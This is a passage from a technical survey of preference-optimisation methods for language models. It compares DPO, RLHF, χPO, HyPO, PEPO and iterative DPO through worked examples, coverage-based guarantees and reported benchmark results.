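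With enough labels, DPO learns that y₂ beats y₁ by 4.5. Going from y₁ to y₂ replaces half a unit of the first feature with half a unit of the second, and so does going from y₂ to y₃. A policy that uses these features must therefore also put y₃ ahead of y₂ by 4.5. At β = 1, the final probabilities are about 0.0001 for y₁, 0.011 for y₂ and 0.989 for y₃. y₂ becomes 30 times less likely, even though annotators prefer it in 99% of its comparisons, because the probability moves to y₃, which is a better response.

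This works only because the features correctly reflect y₃'s true reward. If that reward were −10, the labels on y₁ and y₂ would not change, so training would produce the same policy.

Song and colleagues tested the same idea with 100 responses, each described by 16 features. They drew 10,000 labelled pairs from the first 50 responses and left the best response out of the data. Under DPO, the preferred responses became less likely on average and the unseen best response became more likely. The same happened with online reinforcement learning on a learned reward, so the drop in the preferred responses' probability isn't specific to DPO.

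They then removed the shared features, so that learning about one response gave no information about another. Each of the 500 responses had a random reward between −10 and 10, and the 10,000 pairs covered only half of the responses. DPO increased the average probability of the unseen half, although the data contained no information about their quality.

The direction of that drift probably depends on the set-up. If each response had its own softmax score and the policy started uniform, plain gradient descent would leave the unseen scores unchanged, and the growth of the winners would reduce the unseen responses' share of the probability. But the loss itself doesn't determine the direction, because it depends only on the ratios between seen responses. The formal coverage conditions in the next section describe when the data do determine what happens to unseen responses.

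*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the upward push on chosen responses from the downward push on rejected ones. The downward push did not clearly help steer the model towards target responses like those in the training data, but later in training it helped shape behaviour on different data. The paper suggests this may partly explain why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

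### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy adds a supervised term, −λ log π(y_w|x), to the loss, which gives the chosen gradient more weight than the rejected one. In the earlier example, with gradients of length 1 and 2, the chosen response becomes more likely once its gradient has at least 1.6 times the weight of the rejected one. Above 2.5 times, the rejected response also becomes more likely.

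The ratio is hard to control because the DPO part of the gradient shrinks as the margin grows, while the supervised part doesn't. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the ratio is 1.2 at a margin of 0 and about 16 at a margin of 5. On pairs the model already separates well, training becomes close to ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues propose in *Smaug*, puts a penalty inside the logistic function instead:

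L = −log σ(margin − λ max(0, log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π(y_w|x))).

DPO-Positive's penalty applies only when the chosen response is less likely than under the reference policy. While it applies, the ratio of the weights is 1 + λ/β, whatever the margin. In Yuan and colleagues' runs on Mistral 7B, DPO-Positive and three methods with a supervised term all raised the chosen log-probability. All four methods also work against benign displacement. In Song and colleagues' example, they would keep probability on y₂ that should go to y₃.

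Yuan and colleagues propose dividing each gradient by its length, which sets the ratio to a value that meets both conditions. But each update then needs two separate gradients instead of one combined one.

Filtering keeps the loss unchanged and removes the pairs that make the chosen response less likely. Razin and colleagues kept the 5% of their refusal data with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. This prevented the drop in refusals and raised refusal rates more than adding a supervised term did. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more brought the drop back. Computing the scores takes only one pass through the data. However, the scores depend on the model, and the method discards most of the labels.

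Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to fine-tune on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO. This makes the rejected responses more likely, so that pushing them down causes less squeezing. They compared the result with the usual procedure after the same amount of DPO:

| DPO epochs | Win rate, ChatGPT as judge | Win rate, Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
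| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The model starts out slightly worse, as expected after training on rejected answers, and then overtakes the baseline. At two epochs, the gain is large when ChatGPT is the judge but close to zero when Claude is. The method also seems a poor fit for safety data, where it would begin by training the model to write the harmful responses.

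## What a fixed dataset can and cannot guarantee

In the earlier example with three responses A, B and C, β is 0.5 and the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the dataset compares only A with B, it fixes the odds of A against B at about 12.3:1 but leaves C's probability free, so many policies share the same minimal loss. The table compares two of these policies with the reference, for two possible values of C's true reward.

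| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | Expected reward if C is worth −5 | Expected reward if C is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.69 | −0.50 | 0.90 |
| Perfect fit, 20% on C | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.58 | −0.26 | 1.14 |
| Perfect fit, 60% on C | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.58 | −2.63 | 1.57 |

If C has a reward of −5, one perfect fit is slightly better than the reference and the other is far worse, so the loss can fall while the reward also falls. If C has a reward of 2, the policy with more probability on C is better. The policy that maximises J gives C a probability of 0.73 when C's reward is 2 and about 2 in a million when it is −5. Annotators who compare only A with B give the same labels either way, so no learner can determine from these pairs alone whether C's reward is 2 or −5.

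An explicit reward model doesn't solve this problem. Its reward for C is also a guess, and if that guess is 2 when the true reward is −5, the second stage of RLHF puts 73% of the probability on C. The expected reward is then −3.41, lower than for either DPO policy in the table. Sampling C during training doesn't help either, because the same reward model scores the sample.

The example is extreme because the dataset omits a common response, C. If the reference policy had generated the pairs, 36% of them would include C. But when responses are long, every dataset omits nearly everything a policy could write. A useful guarantee therefore has to limit how much larger the error can be on unobserved responses the policy writes than on observed ones.

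### Global and local coverage

Song and colleagues describe that limit in terms of coverage. They assume that the reference policy generated the dataset's responses, and look at the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). If the ratio is 50, the policy writes a response 50 times as often as it appears in the data, so an error in that response's reward matters 50 times as much.

Global coverage requires this ratio to be at most some constant C_glo for every policy, prompt and response. If we allow all policies, one of them gives the rarest response a probability of 1, so C_glo is 1 divided by the smallest reference probability. For A, B and C, it is 5.

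Local coverage, with constant C_KL, applies the same requirement only to policies whose reverse KL from the reference is below a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.5 in the example, a policy can raise C's probability to at most about 0.66, so C_KL is about 3.3. C_KL cannot exceed C_glo because it is a maximum over a subset of the policies considered for C_glo.

### How DPO can fail with accurate rewards

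Song and colleagues' Proposition 4.1 assumes, in DPO's favour, that the implicit reward matches the true reward with a mean squared error of at most ε on responses drawn from the reference policy. The match includes the offset for each prompt, which preference labels can't identify. Even under this assumption, a policy can have J = −∞ if global coverage fails because the reference policy gives some response zero probability.

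The proof uses three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, and the reference policy can produce only the first two. Suppose a policy's implicit rewards for y₁ and y₂ are both too low by √ε, so the mean squared error is ε. Its probabilities for these responses are then those of π* multiplied by exp(−√ε/β). They add up to less than 1, and the remainder must go to y₃. With √ε = 0.05 and β = 0.5, y₃ gets a probability of 9.5%. Since the reference policy gives y₃ zero probability, the reverse KL is infinite.

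The two errors cancel in this construction, so the margin between y₁ and y₂ is exactly right. The policy therefore also minimises the DPO loss, and more labels on y₁ and y₂ wouldn't rule it out. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO, even when the policy minimises the expected IPO loss, so IPO's finite target margin doesn't prevent this problem.

### The guarantees for DPO and for RLHF

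Global coverage is enough to rule out such failures. Theorem 4.1 states that, under the same accuracy assumption,

J(π*) − J(π_DPO) = O(C_glo √ε).

The proof uses the fact that DPO's policy maximises J for its own implicit reward. If that policy falls short of π*, the implicit reward must be wrong about the difference between π*'s responses and those of DPO's policy. The assumption limits the error only on reference responses. Moving from a pair of reference responses to one response from each policy can multiply the mean squared error by up to C_glo², which becomes a factor of C_glo after taking the square root.

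For RLHF, Song and colleagues add the assumption that the learned reward r̂ always lies between −R′ and R′. Lemma 4.1 then states that

KL(π_RLHF‖π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β.

The reference policy has no KL penalty, and no policy's average learned reward can exceed the reference's by more than 2R′. A policy with a penalty above 2R′ would therefore score worse than the reference, so the second stage of RLHF would not produce it. Since the penalty is β times the KL divergence, the divergence can be at most 2R′/β, which is 8 when R′ = 2 and β = 0.5.

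Local coverage is now enough, because the policy can't leave the region with KL below 2R′/β. If the learned reward has a mean squared error of at most ε on reference responses, Theorem 4.2 gives

J(π*) − J(π_RLHF) ≤ O(C_KL √ε).

The two bounds differ only in the coverage constant, so the bound for RLHF is never worse at equal accuracy and can be much better. DPO uses the same β, but its loss applies the penalty only through the responses in the dataset. DPO therefore does not cap the reverse KL, and its guarantee has to allow for every policy that fits the data, however far from the reference.

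### How much of the separation survives in practice

A language model's softmax gives every response some probability, so the global coverage constant C_glo is finite. But there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible 200-token responses, so at least one must have a reference probability of 10⁻⁹⁴⁰ or less. C_glo is then at least 10⁹⁴⁰, which makes the bound in Theorem 4.1 too large to be useful.

The drop in J is also finite. If the 9.5% in the proof went to a response with a reference probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, the KL penalty would lower J by about 6.5, plus any lost reward. Proposition 4.1 exaggerates the worst case for real models, but its main point still holds because the pairs don't exclude the bad policy.

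The proposition shows only that a bad policy can fit the data, not that gradient descent will find it. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is statistical and leaves out optimisation. A policy that starts at the reference and takes small steps may never reach the worst policy that fits the data, although the displacement experiments show that it can still move a lot of probability to unlabelled responses.

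RLHF's advantage also depends on the reward being bounded. Song and colleagues point out that RLHF also fails on their counterexample if the learned reward of y₃ can grow without limit. They consider the bound realistic because developers routinely clip or normalise reward scores, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit. If DPO could discard every policy with a reverse KL of 2R′/β or more, it would get the same guarantee as RLHF. Checking a policy's reverse KL requires sampling from it, which is the idea behind their hybrid method, HyPO.

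A small KL also does not ensure good local coverage. Suppose a policy gives a probability of 10% to a response that has a reference probability of 1 in 12.5 billion, and leaves the relative odds of all other responses unchanged. Its reverse KL is only 2, but the ratio of policy to reference probability for that response is 1.25 billion. Song and colleagues note that the largest ratio can be as high as exp(KL/π(y|x)), so an error can be exponentially larger under the policy than on the data. Theorem 4.2 is useful only if C_KL is moderate.

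If the reward is bounded, the formula for π* implies that no ratio at the exact optimum can exceed exp(2R′/β), which is about 500 million when R′ = 1 and β = 0.1. That is far below the worst case of 10⁹⁴⁰ but still too large for a practical guarantee. The size of this bound suggests that the KL penalty itself is part of the problem, whether or not the method samples from its own policy.

### Choosing the policy with the best worst case

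Researchers in offline reinforcement learning faced this problem before DPO existed. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), an overview of the theory, distinguishes between algorithms that need data covering every policy and pessimistic algorithms, which need data covering only the policy they are trying to match. A pessimistic algorithm ranks options by the lowest reward that is still plausible given the data.

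Suppose the estimated reward of each response y is off by at most w(y), and the learner picks the response with the highest estimate minus w(y). The true reward of its choice is at least that lower bound, which is at least the lower bound of any rival. A rival's lower bound is at most 2w(rival) below its true reward, so the learner's choice is at most 2w(rival) worse than the rival, however large the errors on other responses. A learner that picks the highest estimate has no such guarantee, because that estimate may have a huge error.

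In the opening example, a pessimist would assume that C is worth −5 and never answer C. If this cautious policy keeps the correct odds between A and B, its expected reward is 0.92, whatever C is worth. That is more than the reference policy earns, which is −0.50 if C is worth −5 and 0.90 if C is worth 2. But if C is worth 2, the cautious policy earns less than the policy that maximises J, which has an expected reward of 1.71.

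*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) applied this principle to preference data. Its algorithm fits a reward by maximum likelihood, collects every reward that fits the labels nearly as well, and looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable of them. It can match any target policy that the data cover, and the number of pairs it needs grows only polynomially.

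*Sail into the Headwind* (2024) gives a formula for the coverage coefficient in that guarantee. For each candidate reward, it takes the average error in the reward difference between the target policy's responses and a baseline policy's, and divides it by the root-mean-square error in reward differences on the data. The coefficient is the largest such ratio, or zero if none is positive. The baseline is necessary because labels reveal only differences between rewards. Suppose the data compare only A with B, and the baseline policy always answers B. The coefficient is at most 1 for a policy that always answers A, but it is infinite for a policy that always answers C if some candidate reward is right about A and B but undervalues C.

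A fixed dataset can support a guarantee if it covers a single good policy, a weaker requirement than the local coverage in Theorem 4.2. But Song and colleagues describe the algorithm that achieves this as computationally intractable and hard to scale to language models, since it has to search over a set of rewards for each policy it considers. They conjecture that ordinary RLHF can't achieve the same guarantee, because its KL penalty isn't strong enough to make it pessimistic.

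### A stronger penalty than KL

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue against the KL penalty. They cite an analysis by Zhu and colleagues in which both PPO and DPO need coverage of all policies, even though PPO samples from its own policy. They propose penalising the average of the ratio π/π_ref over the policy's responses, whereas the reverse KL is the average of the ratio's logarithm. The average ratio equals 1 plus twice the χ²-divergence, so they call the approach χ²-regularisation.

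In the earlier case of a response with a ratio of 1.25 billion and a probability of 10%, the response adds about 2.1 to the reverse KL and 125 million to the average ratio. The larger penalty is appropriate because the average ratio limits how far an error can grow. Huang and colleagues show that the error in reward differences on a policy's own responses is at most about

√(average ratio × mean squared error on the data).

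To avoid training a separate reward model, they repeat DPO's derivation with the new penalty. The result, χPO, replaces log z in the DPO loss with

φ(z) = z + log z, where z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x),

and clips the resulting margin so that it can't exceed twice the largest possible reward. The logarithm stays because a pure χ² penalty can push a probability to exactly zero, which breaks the link between reward and policy. Its weight can be as small as one likes without affecting the guarantee.

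The extra z makes it much harder for a policy to put high probability on a rare response. If β = 0.1 and the rejected response keeps its reference probability, a margin of 1 requires the chosen response to become 22,000 times as likely as before under DPO, but only about 8.8 times as likely under χPO. For rewards between 0 and R, the highest possible ratio of policy to reference probability at the optimum is of order exp(R/β) under the KL penalty and 1 + R/β under the mixed one.

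Huang and colleagues measure success by expected reward without a KL penalty. Let C be the average ratio for a comparison policy, n the number of pairs, |Π| the number of policies in the class and δ the permitted probability of failure. With V as a limit on the differences in implicit reward, χPO's shortfall against every comparison policy is at most of order

V e²ᴿ √(C log(|Π|/δ)/n) + βC + V² e⁴ᴿ log(|Π|/δ)/(βn).

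The first term is the error in estimating rewards on the comparison policy's responses. The second is the loss from caution, which grows with β, and the third is the loss from too little caution, which grows as β shrinks. None of the terms depends on how well the data cover any other policy. With the best β, the number of pairs needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to C.

### What the χPO guarantee costs

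The exponential factors are the most obvious drawback. If rewards range from 0 to 5, e²ᴿ is already about 22,000. Huang and colleagues regard this dependence as inherent in the Bradley-Terry model. When two rewards differ by 10, only about 1 label in 22,000 favours the worse response, so distinguishing a difference of 10 from one of 12 takes a great many labels.

The best β depends on C, which nobody knows in advance. A β chosen without knowing C gives a weaker bound, in which the number of pairs needed grows with C². The theorem also assumes that the policy class contains the optimum for the new objective and that the reference policy generated the pairs. The second assumption often fails in practice.

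A less visible limitation is the assumption behind V, which applies to every policy in the class and every response, including unlabelled ones, and limits all the ratios to roughly V/β. Song and colleagues make a similar assumption, a bounded reward, for RLHF but not for DPO. Huang and colleagues defend the limit on the ratios by arguing that the optimum for their objective satisfies such a limit anyway, whereas the optimum for the KL objective can have exponentially large ratios. But a real network can represent policies that break the limit, and clipping the margin in the loss affects only the labelled pairs.

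### Four responses where the penalty makes the difference

Huang and colleagues illustrate the gap between the methods with a small problem. The reference policy gives one safe response a probability of ½, each of two rare responses a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of preference pairs, and a fourth response the remaining probability. The safe response has a reward of ½, one of the rare responses has a reward of 1, and the other two responses have a reward of 0. The learner knows all of this except which rare response has the reward of 1.

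For large n, there is about a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the learner may then settle on the wrong one. The table shows the resulting policies for n = 100 and β = 0.1, calculated from the formulas for the two optima.

| | Probability of the safe response | Probability of the wrong rare response | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| χPO | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.47 |

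DPO and χPO make the same mistake about the reward, but it does χPO little harm. DPO also lowers the probability of the safe response, the best one in the data, from 0.50 to 0.40. This is another case of likelihood displacement, which χPO avoids.

Raising β to 0.2 increases DPO's expected reward to 0.42, so the example doesn't show that DPO fails at every β. Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to prove that no choice of β gives DPO a comparable guarantee.

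They also compared the methods by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged the summaries, and the win rates are averages over three seeds.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

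At the usual setting of one epoch and β = 0.05, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. χPO's advantage is that it tolerates long training and a weak penalty much better, not that its best result is higher. Some of this advantage is expected, because the same β means a stronger penalty in χPO. χPO can still over-optimise, as its drop to 48.0% after four epochs shows.

### Supervised terms as a form of pessimism

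Pessimism can also enter through a supervised term like those that developers add to prevent displacement. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO*, show how the two are connected. They start from the reward-model loss and add a penalty equal to the highest regularised value that any policy could get from that reward, relative to a baseline policy. A reward function that promises a lot for responses the baseline rarely gives then has a high loss. When they rewrite this objective in terms of the policy, the penalty becomes

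−βη × the average of log π(y|x) over the baseline policy's responses,

plus a constant, where η sets the degree of pessimism. This is ordinary supervised training on the baseline's responses. If the baseline represents the data, the term holds probability on the kind of response that annotators have judged and keeps it away from the rest.

The full method, DPO-COV, also corrects for corrupted labels and penalises length. Its proven error rates match the best known ones for clean data without a length penalty. It is almost as simple to run as DPO but has more settings to tune.

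The same paper proves that ordinary RLHF and DPO are equivalent if DPO is restricted to policies that are optimal for some reward in the reward model's class. If that class is bounded, DPO's implicit rewards are bounded too, up to a constant for each prompt, which rules out the counterexample with unlimited rewards. An ordinary DPO run doesn't impose this restriction, so the proof doesn't contradict Song and colleagues.

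Huang and colleagues doubt that supervised terms are a general solution. Existing guarantees that need coverage of only one policy assume a convex policy class, in which any mixture of two member policies is also a member. Neural networks don't satisfy this assumption, and Huang and colleagues prove that DPO with a supervised term can fail without it, as in their four-response problem.

### A guarantee without added pessimism

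Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, give a guarantee for DPO, IPO and related losses without adding a pessimistic term. They compare the trained policy with the one that minimises the expected loss on every possible pair, which is π* for DPO with Bradley-Terry labels. The data must cover this one comparison policy, meaning that any candidate's error on the comparison policy's responses is at most a constant times the candidate's error on the data. The A-and-B dataset does not meet this condition, because a policy can be wrong about C and have no error on the data.

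Their result doesn't refute Proposition 4.1, because they assume a fixed limit on how low the log-probability of any response can be under any policy, which excludes zero probabilities. For long text this limit has to be loose, because the log-probabilities are so low. They also bound a different quantity, KL(π*‖π), which averages over responses from π* instead of the trained policy.

The bound gets worse as the curvature of the loss falls. DPO's logistic loss has a curvature of 0.25 at a margin of 0 but only 0.000045 at a margin of 10, while IPO's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere. Agarwal and colleagues therefore expected IPO to do better than DPO, and found that it did on a summarisation task. Dropping the reference policy from the loss made results slightly but consistently worse.

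### When the source of the responses is unknown

χPO and supervised terms both rely on knowing roughly which distribution produced the dataset. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, replace that knowledge with disagreement between models. Their method, PEPO, splits the data into L parts and trains a separate DPO-style policy on each. For every response it takes the lowest probability that any of them gives, after an adjustment that puts them on a common scale, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

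Suppose one policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.55, 0.05 and 0.40, and another gives them 0.85, 0.07 and 0.08. Ignoring the adjustment, the lowest values for each are 0.55, 0.05 and 0.08, which rescale to 0.81, 0.07 and 0.12. C ends up close to the lower of its two estimates. This works only if the policies differ where the data doesn't determine the probabilities. If C's probability shifted the same way in every policy, the similar values would look like evidence.

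Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO needs the dataset to cover only the comparison policy, but their theorem treats every prompt and response as a separate table entry. The number of preference pairs it requires grows with the square of the number of possible responses, which is impractical for text. It also requires an ensemble of about 3.5 × log(prompts × responses²/δ) policies. For a single prompt with 10⁹⁴⁰ possible responses, that is about 15,000 policies, whereas the experiments worked best with two or three. The theory explains why the method might work, but its guarantee doesn't cover those experiments.

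The measured gains are still substantial. Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many models, including GPT-4, so the conditions for the rival guarantees don't hold. They report win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, at each method's best epoch.

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with a supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
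| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

DPO's win rate rose for a few epochs and then fell sharply, while PEPO's levelled off. Stopping DPO at its lowest validation loss didn't select its best checkpoint. PEPO takes more compute to use, because it runs the whole ensemble for every generated token. It also doesn't produce a single set of weights that developers could train further. Barla and colleagues leave open whether any DPO-like method can work for general policy classes when the source of the data is unknown.

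### Limits that apply to every offline method

Pessimism reduces how much coverage a learner needs, but the learner still needs some. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2021 result by Rashidinejad and colleagues for standard offline reinforcement learning, where the learner observes rewards directly. A finite number of samples is enough to come close to the optimal policy if the data cover it, but without that coverage no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that collected the data.

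Coverage of one good policy is also not enough when preferences don't follow a single reward. With cyclic preferences there may be no best response, so Huang and colleagues aim for a policy that no other policy beats on average. They construct two cases that differ only in what annotators prefer. In both, the data cover such a policy well, with a largest ratio of at most 2. Yet every offline algorithm falls short on at least one of them by an amount that doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. The guarantees for pessimistic methods therefore depend on the Bradley-Terry model or something like it.

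Even when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* cites worst-case results in which both online and offline learners need roughly as many samples as the optimal policy's coverage ratio, which can grow exponentially in 1/β. The paper adds a coverage-dependent lower bound on the error that remains after that many samples for every purely offline method, including DPO. If a model other than the reference policy wrote the responses, the relevant coverage ratio is measured against that model.

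## What sampling from the current policy adds

A method that samples from the current policy can base each update on the reward of those samples, measure the reverse KL directly, and get labels on responses that the policy has only recently become likely to produce. A method can have some of these benefits without the others. PPO has the first two, with scores from a fixed reward model. Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), from Song and colleagues, uses its samples only to control the KL divergence, and on-policy DPO uses them only to get new labels.

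### When a step is sure to raise the reward

Reinforcement learning has a guarantee that a small enough update will not lower the expected reward. Let A_old(s, a) be the advantage of token a over the old policy's average choice in state s, the text so far. If η(π) is the expected total reward of a policy and γ is a factor slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards, then

η(π_new) = η(π_old) + the average of Σ_t γᵗ A_old(s_t, a_t) over text written by π_new.

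This identity is hard to use because the new policy hasn't generated any text yet. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) uses an approximation, L(π_new), which takes the states from the old policy's text and changes only the choice of the next token. L and η have the same value and gradient at the old policy. A small enough step that raises L therefore raises η too, but this doesn't determine how small the step has to be.

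Kakade and Langford gave an explicit answer in 2002 for updates that mix two policies, π_new = (1 − α)π_old + απ′, where π′ maximises L. In the slightly simplified form that Schulman and colleagues use, their bound is

η(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − 2εγα²/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest average advantage, in absolute value, that π′ achieves in any state. The gain in L is proportional to α and the penalty to α², so a small enough mixture improves the policy whenever π′ has any advantage on average.

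Mixing two neural networks is unwieldy, so Schulman and colleagues extended the bound to any pair of policies. In their version, α is the largest total variation distance in any state, meaning half the sum of the absolute changes in next-token probabilities. The factor of 2 becomes 4, and ε becomes the largest absolute advantage of any token. Because the squared total variation distance never exceeds the KL divergence, it follows that

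η(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − c × max_s KL(π_old‖π_new), with c = 4εγ/(1 − γ)².

The two sides are equal when π_new = π_old. Any policy that raises the right-hand side above this value therefore increases expected reward by at least as much, so repeating the procedure gives a sequence of policies whose expected reward never falls. The KL divergence here is between successive policies, not between the policy and the fixed reference.

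The guarantee requires exact advantages and states from the current policy, so each step needs new samples. The steps must also be tiny. With γ = 0.99, L can rise by at most 200αε, while the penalty is 39,600α²ε, so the bound can't guarantee any improvement once α exceeds about 0.005.

Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that such steps are too small to be practical, so their algorithm, TRPO, maximises L subject to a limit on the KL divergence averaged over states. This gives up the strict guarantee, but *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) shows that the KL limit still bounds how much such a step can worsen the policy. PPO replaces the KL limit with clipping, which takes less computation.

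The original bound still motivates new algorithms. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from it and uses a sharper inequality between total variation and KL divergence, which would halve c. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) restates the bound for whole responses and notes that it holds with the KL in either direction.

Treating a whole response as one action removes the problem of changing states, because the prompts don't depend on the policy. The change in expected reward then exactly equals the average, over the old policy's responses, of π_new/π_old times the advantage. Small steps are still useful because large ratios make a sample estimate of this average very noisy. The KL penalty in J for a given response changes with the policy, so holding it at the old policy's value overstates J(π_new) by β KL(π_new‖π_old).

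GRPO, a relative of PPO, has no critic and instead compares each response's reward with the average for several responses to the same prompt. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that the proof behind PPO's token-by-token reweighting needs a separate advantage for each token, whereas GRPO assigns one to the whole response. They therefore used GRPO only with samples from the current policy.

### The guarantee applies to the learned reward

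In RLHF, the advantages come from the learned reward, so the improvement bound applies to that reward rather than the true one. Sampling from the current policy ensures that the policy improves on the learned reward, but not that the learned reward is accurate. In the earlier example, where the reward model gives C a reward of 2 but its true reward is −5, moving from the reference policy to the optimum for the learned reward raises the average learned reward from 0.90 to 1.71 and lowers the average true reward from −0.50 to −3.41, even though every step could satisfy the bound.

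DPO lacks even the weaker guarantee. Lanchantin and colleagues remark that a lower DPO loss implies nothing definite about expected reward, and this example shows why. Suppose that C's reward is −5, that the reward model is correct, and that each response has its own logit. At the reference policy, an average policy-gradient step raises A's logit by 0.75 and B's by 0.15 and lowers C's by 0.90, in units of the learning rate. A DPO step on the pair A and B raises A's logit and lowers B's by the same amount. It leaves C's logit unchanged because the DPO gradient contains no term for C, even though C is the worst response and the policy generates it 20% of the time.

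### Unlabelled samples and the KL divergence

HyPO is a useful test of KL control because its fresh samples carry no labels or rewards. DPO would match RLHF's guarantee if one could discard every policy whose reverse KL is above a certain limit. Searching through all policies isn't feasible, so Song and colleagues turn the limit into a penalty and minimise

L_DPO + λ KL(π‖π_ref).

They tune λ by experiment, since the exact limit is unknown. Each training step computes the ordinary DPO loss on a batch of labelled pairs, then samples responses to prompts from the current policy. For each sampled response, the gradient of the penalty is

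log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) × ∇ log π(y|x).

An update makes a response less likely if the policy produces it more often than the reference does, and more likely if the policy produces it less often. The average of these updates over the policy's own samples is the exact gradient of the reverse KL.

When the data compare only A with B, the DPO loss can't distinguish a policy that answers C 20% of the time from one that does so 60% of the time. HyPO can, because it also penalises reverse KL, which is 0.19 for the first policy and 0.48 for the second. With a very small λ, HyPO would choose the lowest-KL policy among those that fit the preferences perfectly, which puts 24% on C. If C has a reward of −5, this policy's expected reward is −0.51, about the same as the reference policy's, compared with −2.63 for the policy that puts 60% on C. But HyPO would also put 24% on C if C had a reward of 2 and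 the best policy put 73% on it. The samples are unlabelled, so they can limit the harm from not knowing C's reward but provide no information about what that reward is.

Song and colleagues compared the methods on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, with one pass through the preference pairs. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three seeds, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Pythia model | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL |
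|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% ± 2.5 | 44.9 ± 1.3 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% ± 2.4 | 27.1 ± 2.3 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% ± 0.4 | 69.0 ± 3.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% ± 1.9 | 49.0 ± 4.2 |

KL falls by far more than it varies between seeds. The gain in win rate is fairly clear for the larger model but only suggestive for the smaller one. When both methods trained the larger model for five passes instead of one, HyPO's model also drifted less from the reference.

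HyPO's policies are still a long way from the reference. A reverse KL of 27 means the log-ratio averages 27 over the policy's own summaries, which had at most 53 tokens. A typical summary is therefore hundreds of billions of times as likely under the policy as under the reference. Local coverage at that distance could easily be too poor for the theorem behind HyPO to be useful, so the experiment supports the penalty more than it supports the theorem.

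The same comparison on general chat gave smaller differences. Song and colleagues trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09.

Song and colleagues concede that HyPO's win rate on TL;DR remained below published results for PPO. Part of the difference may be because PPO scores its fresh responses and HyPO doesn't, although the two methods differ in other ways too. HyPO doesn't need a reward model or a critic, but it has to generate text throughout training, so it loses much of DPO's speed.

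### Labels on what the policy now writes

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, by Kim, Yun and colleagues, analyses the remaining benefit. Their Algorithm 1 is a simple form of iterative DPO. Each round samples two responses per prompt from the current policy, gets a label for each pair, and minimises the DPO loss on that batch alone, keeping the original model as the reference.

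Keeping the original reference matters because, if each round used the latest policy as its reference, K perfect rounds would multiply the starting probabilities by exp(Kr/β) instead of exp(r/β). In the three-response example with C worth 2, three such rounds would put 99.4% of the probability on C, whereas the optimum for J puts 73% there.

The theory assumes a linear softmax class, in which π_θ(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(θ·φ(x, y)), where φ is a fixed list of d features. Training changes only the weights θ. The target policy π* has weights θ*, and R limits their size. Kim and colleagues measure coverage by comparing how much the features vary among the sampled responses with how much they vary under π*. C(r) is the worst coverage coefficient of any policy whose weights lie within distance r of θ*. It is 1 when r is zero and can grow as fast as e²ʳ.

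One round of DPO then reduces the distance according to

(new distance)² ≤ constant × C(old distance)/n,

where n is the number of pairs in the batch, apart from a logarithmic factor. If the first batch is large enough to bring the policy closer to π*, the second batch comes from a policy with better coverage. The same number of labels is then more informative, so the distance falls again. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle.

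To see how quickly this can work, suppose that C(r) = e²ʳ, the initial distance is 3, the bound holds with equality, and the batch is just large enough to reduce the distance to 2 in the first round.

| Round | Distance before | Coverage coefficient | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 403 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 55 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 4.4 | 0.21 |
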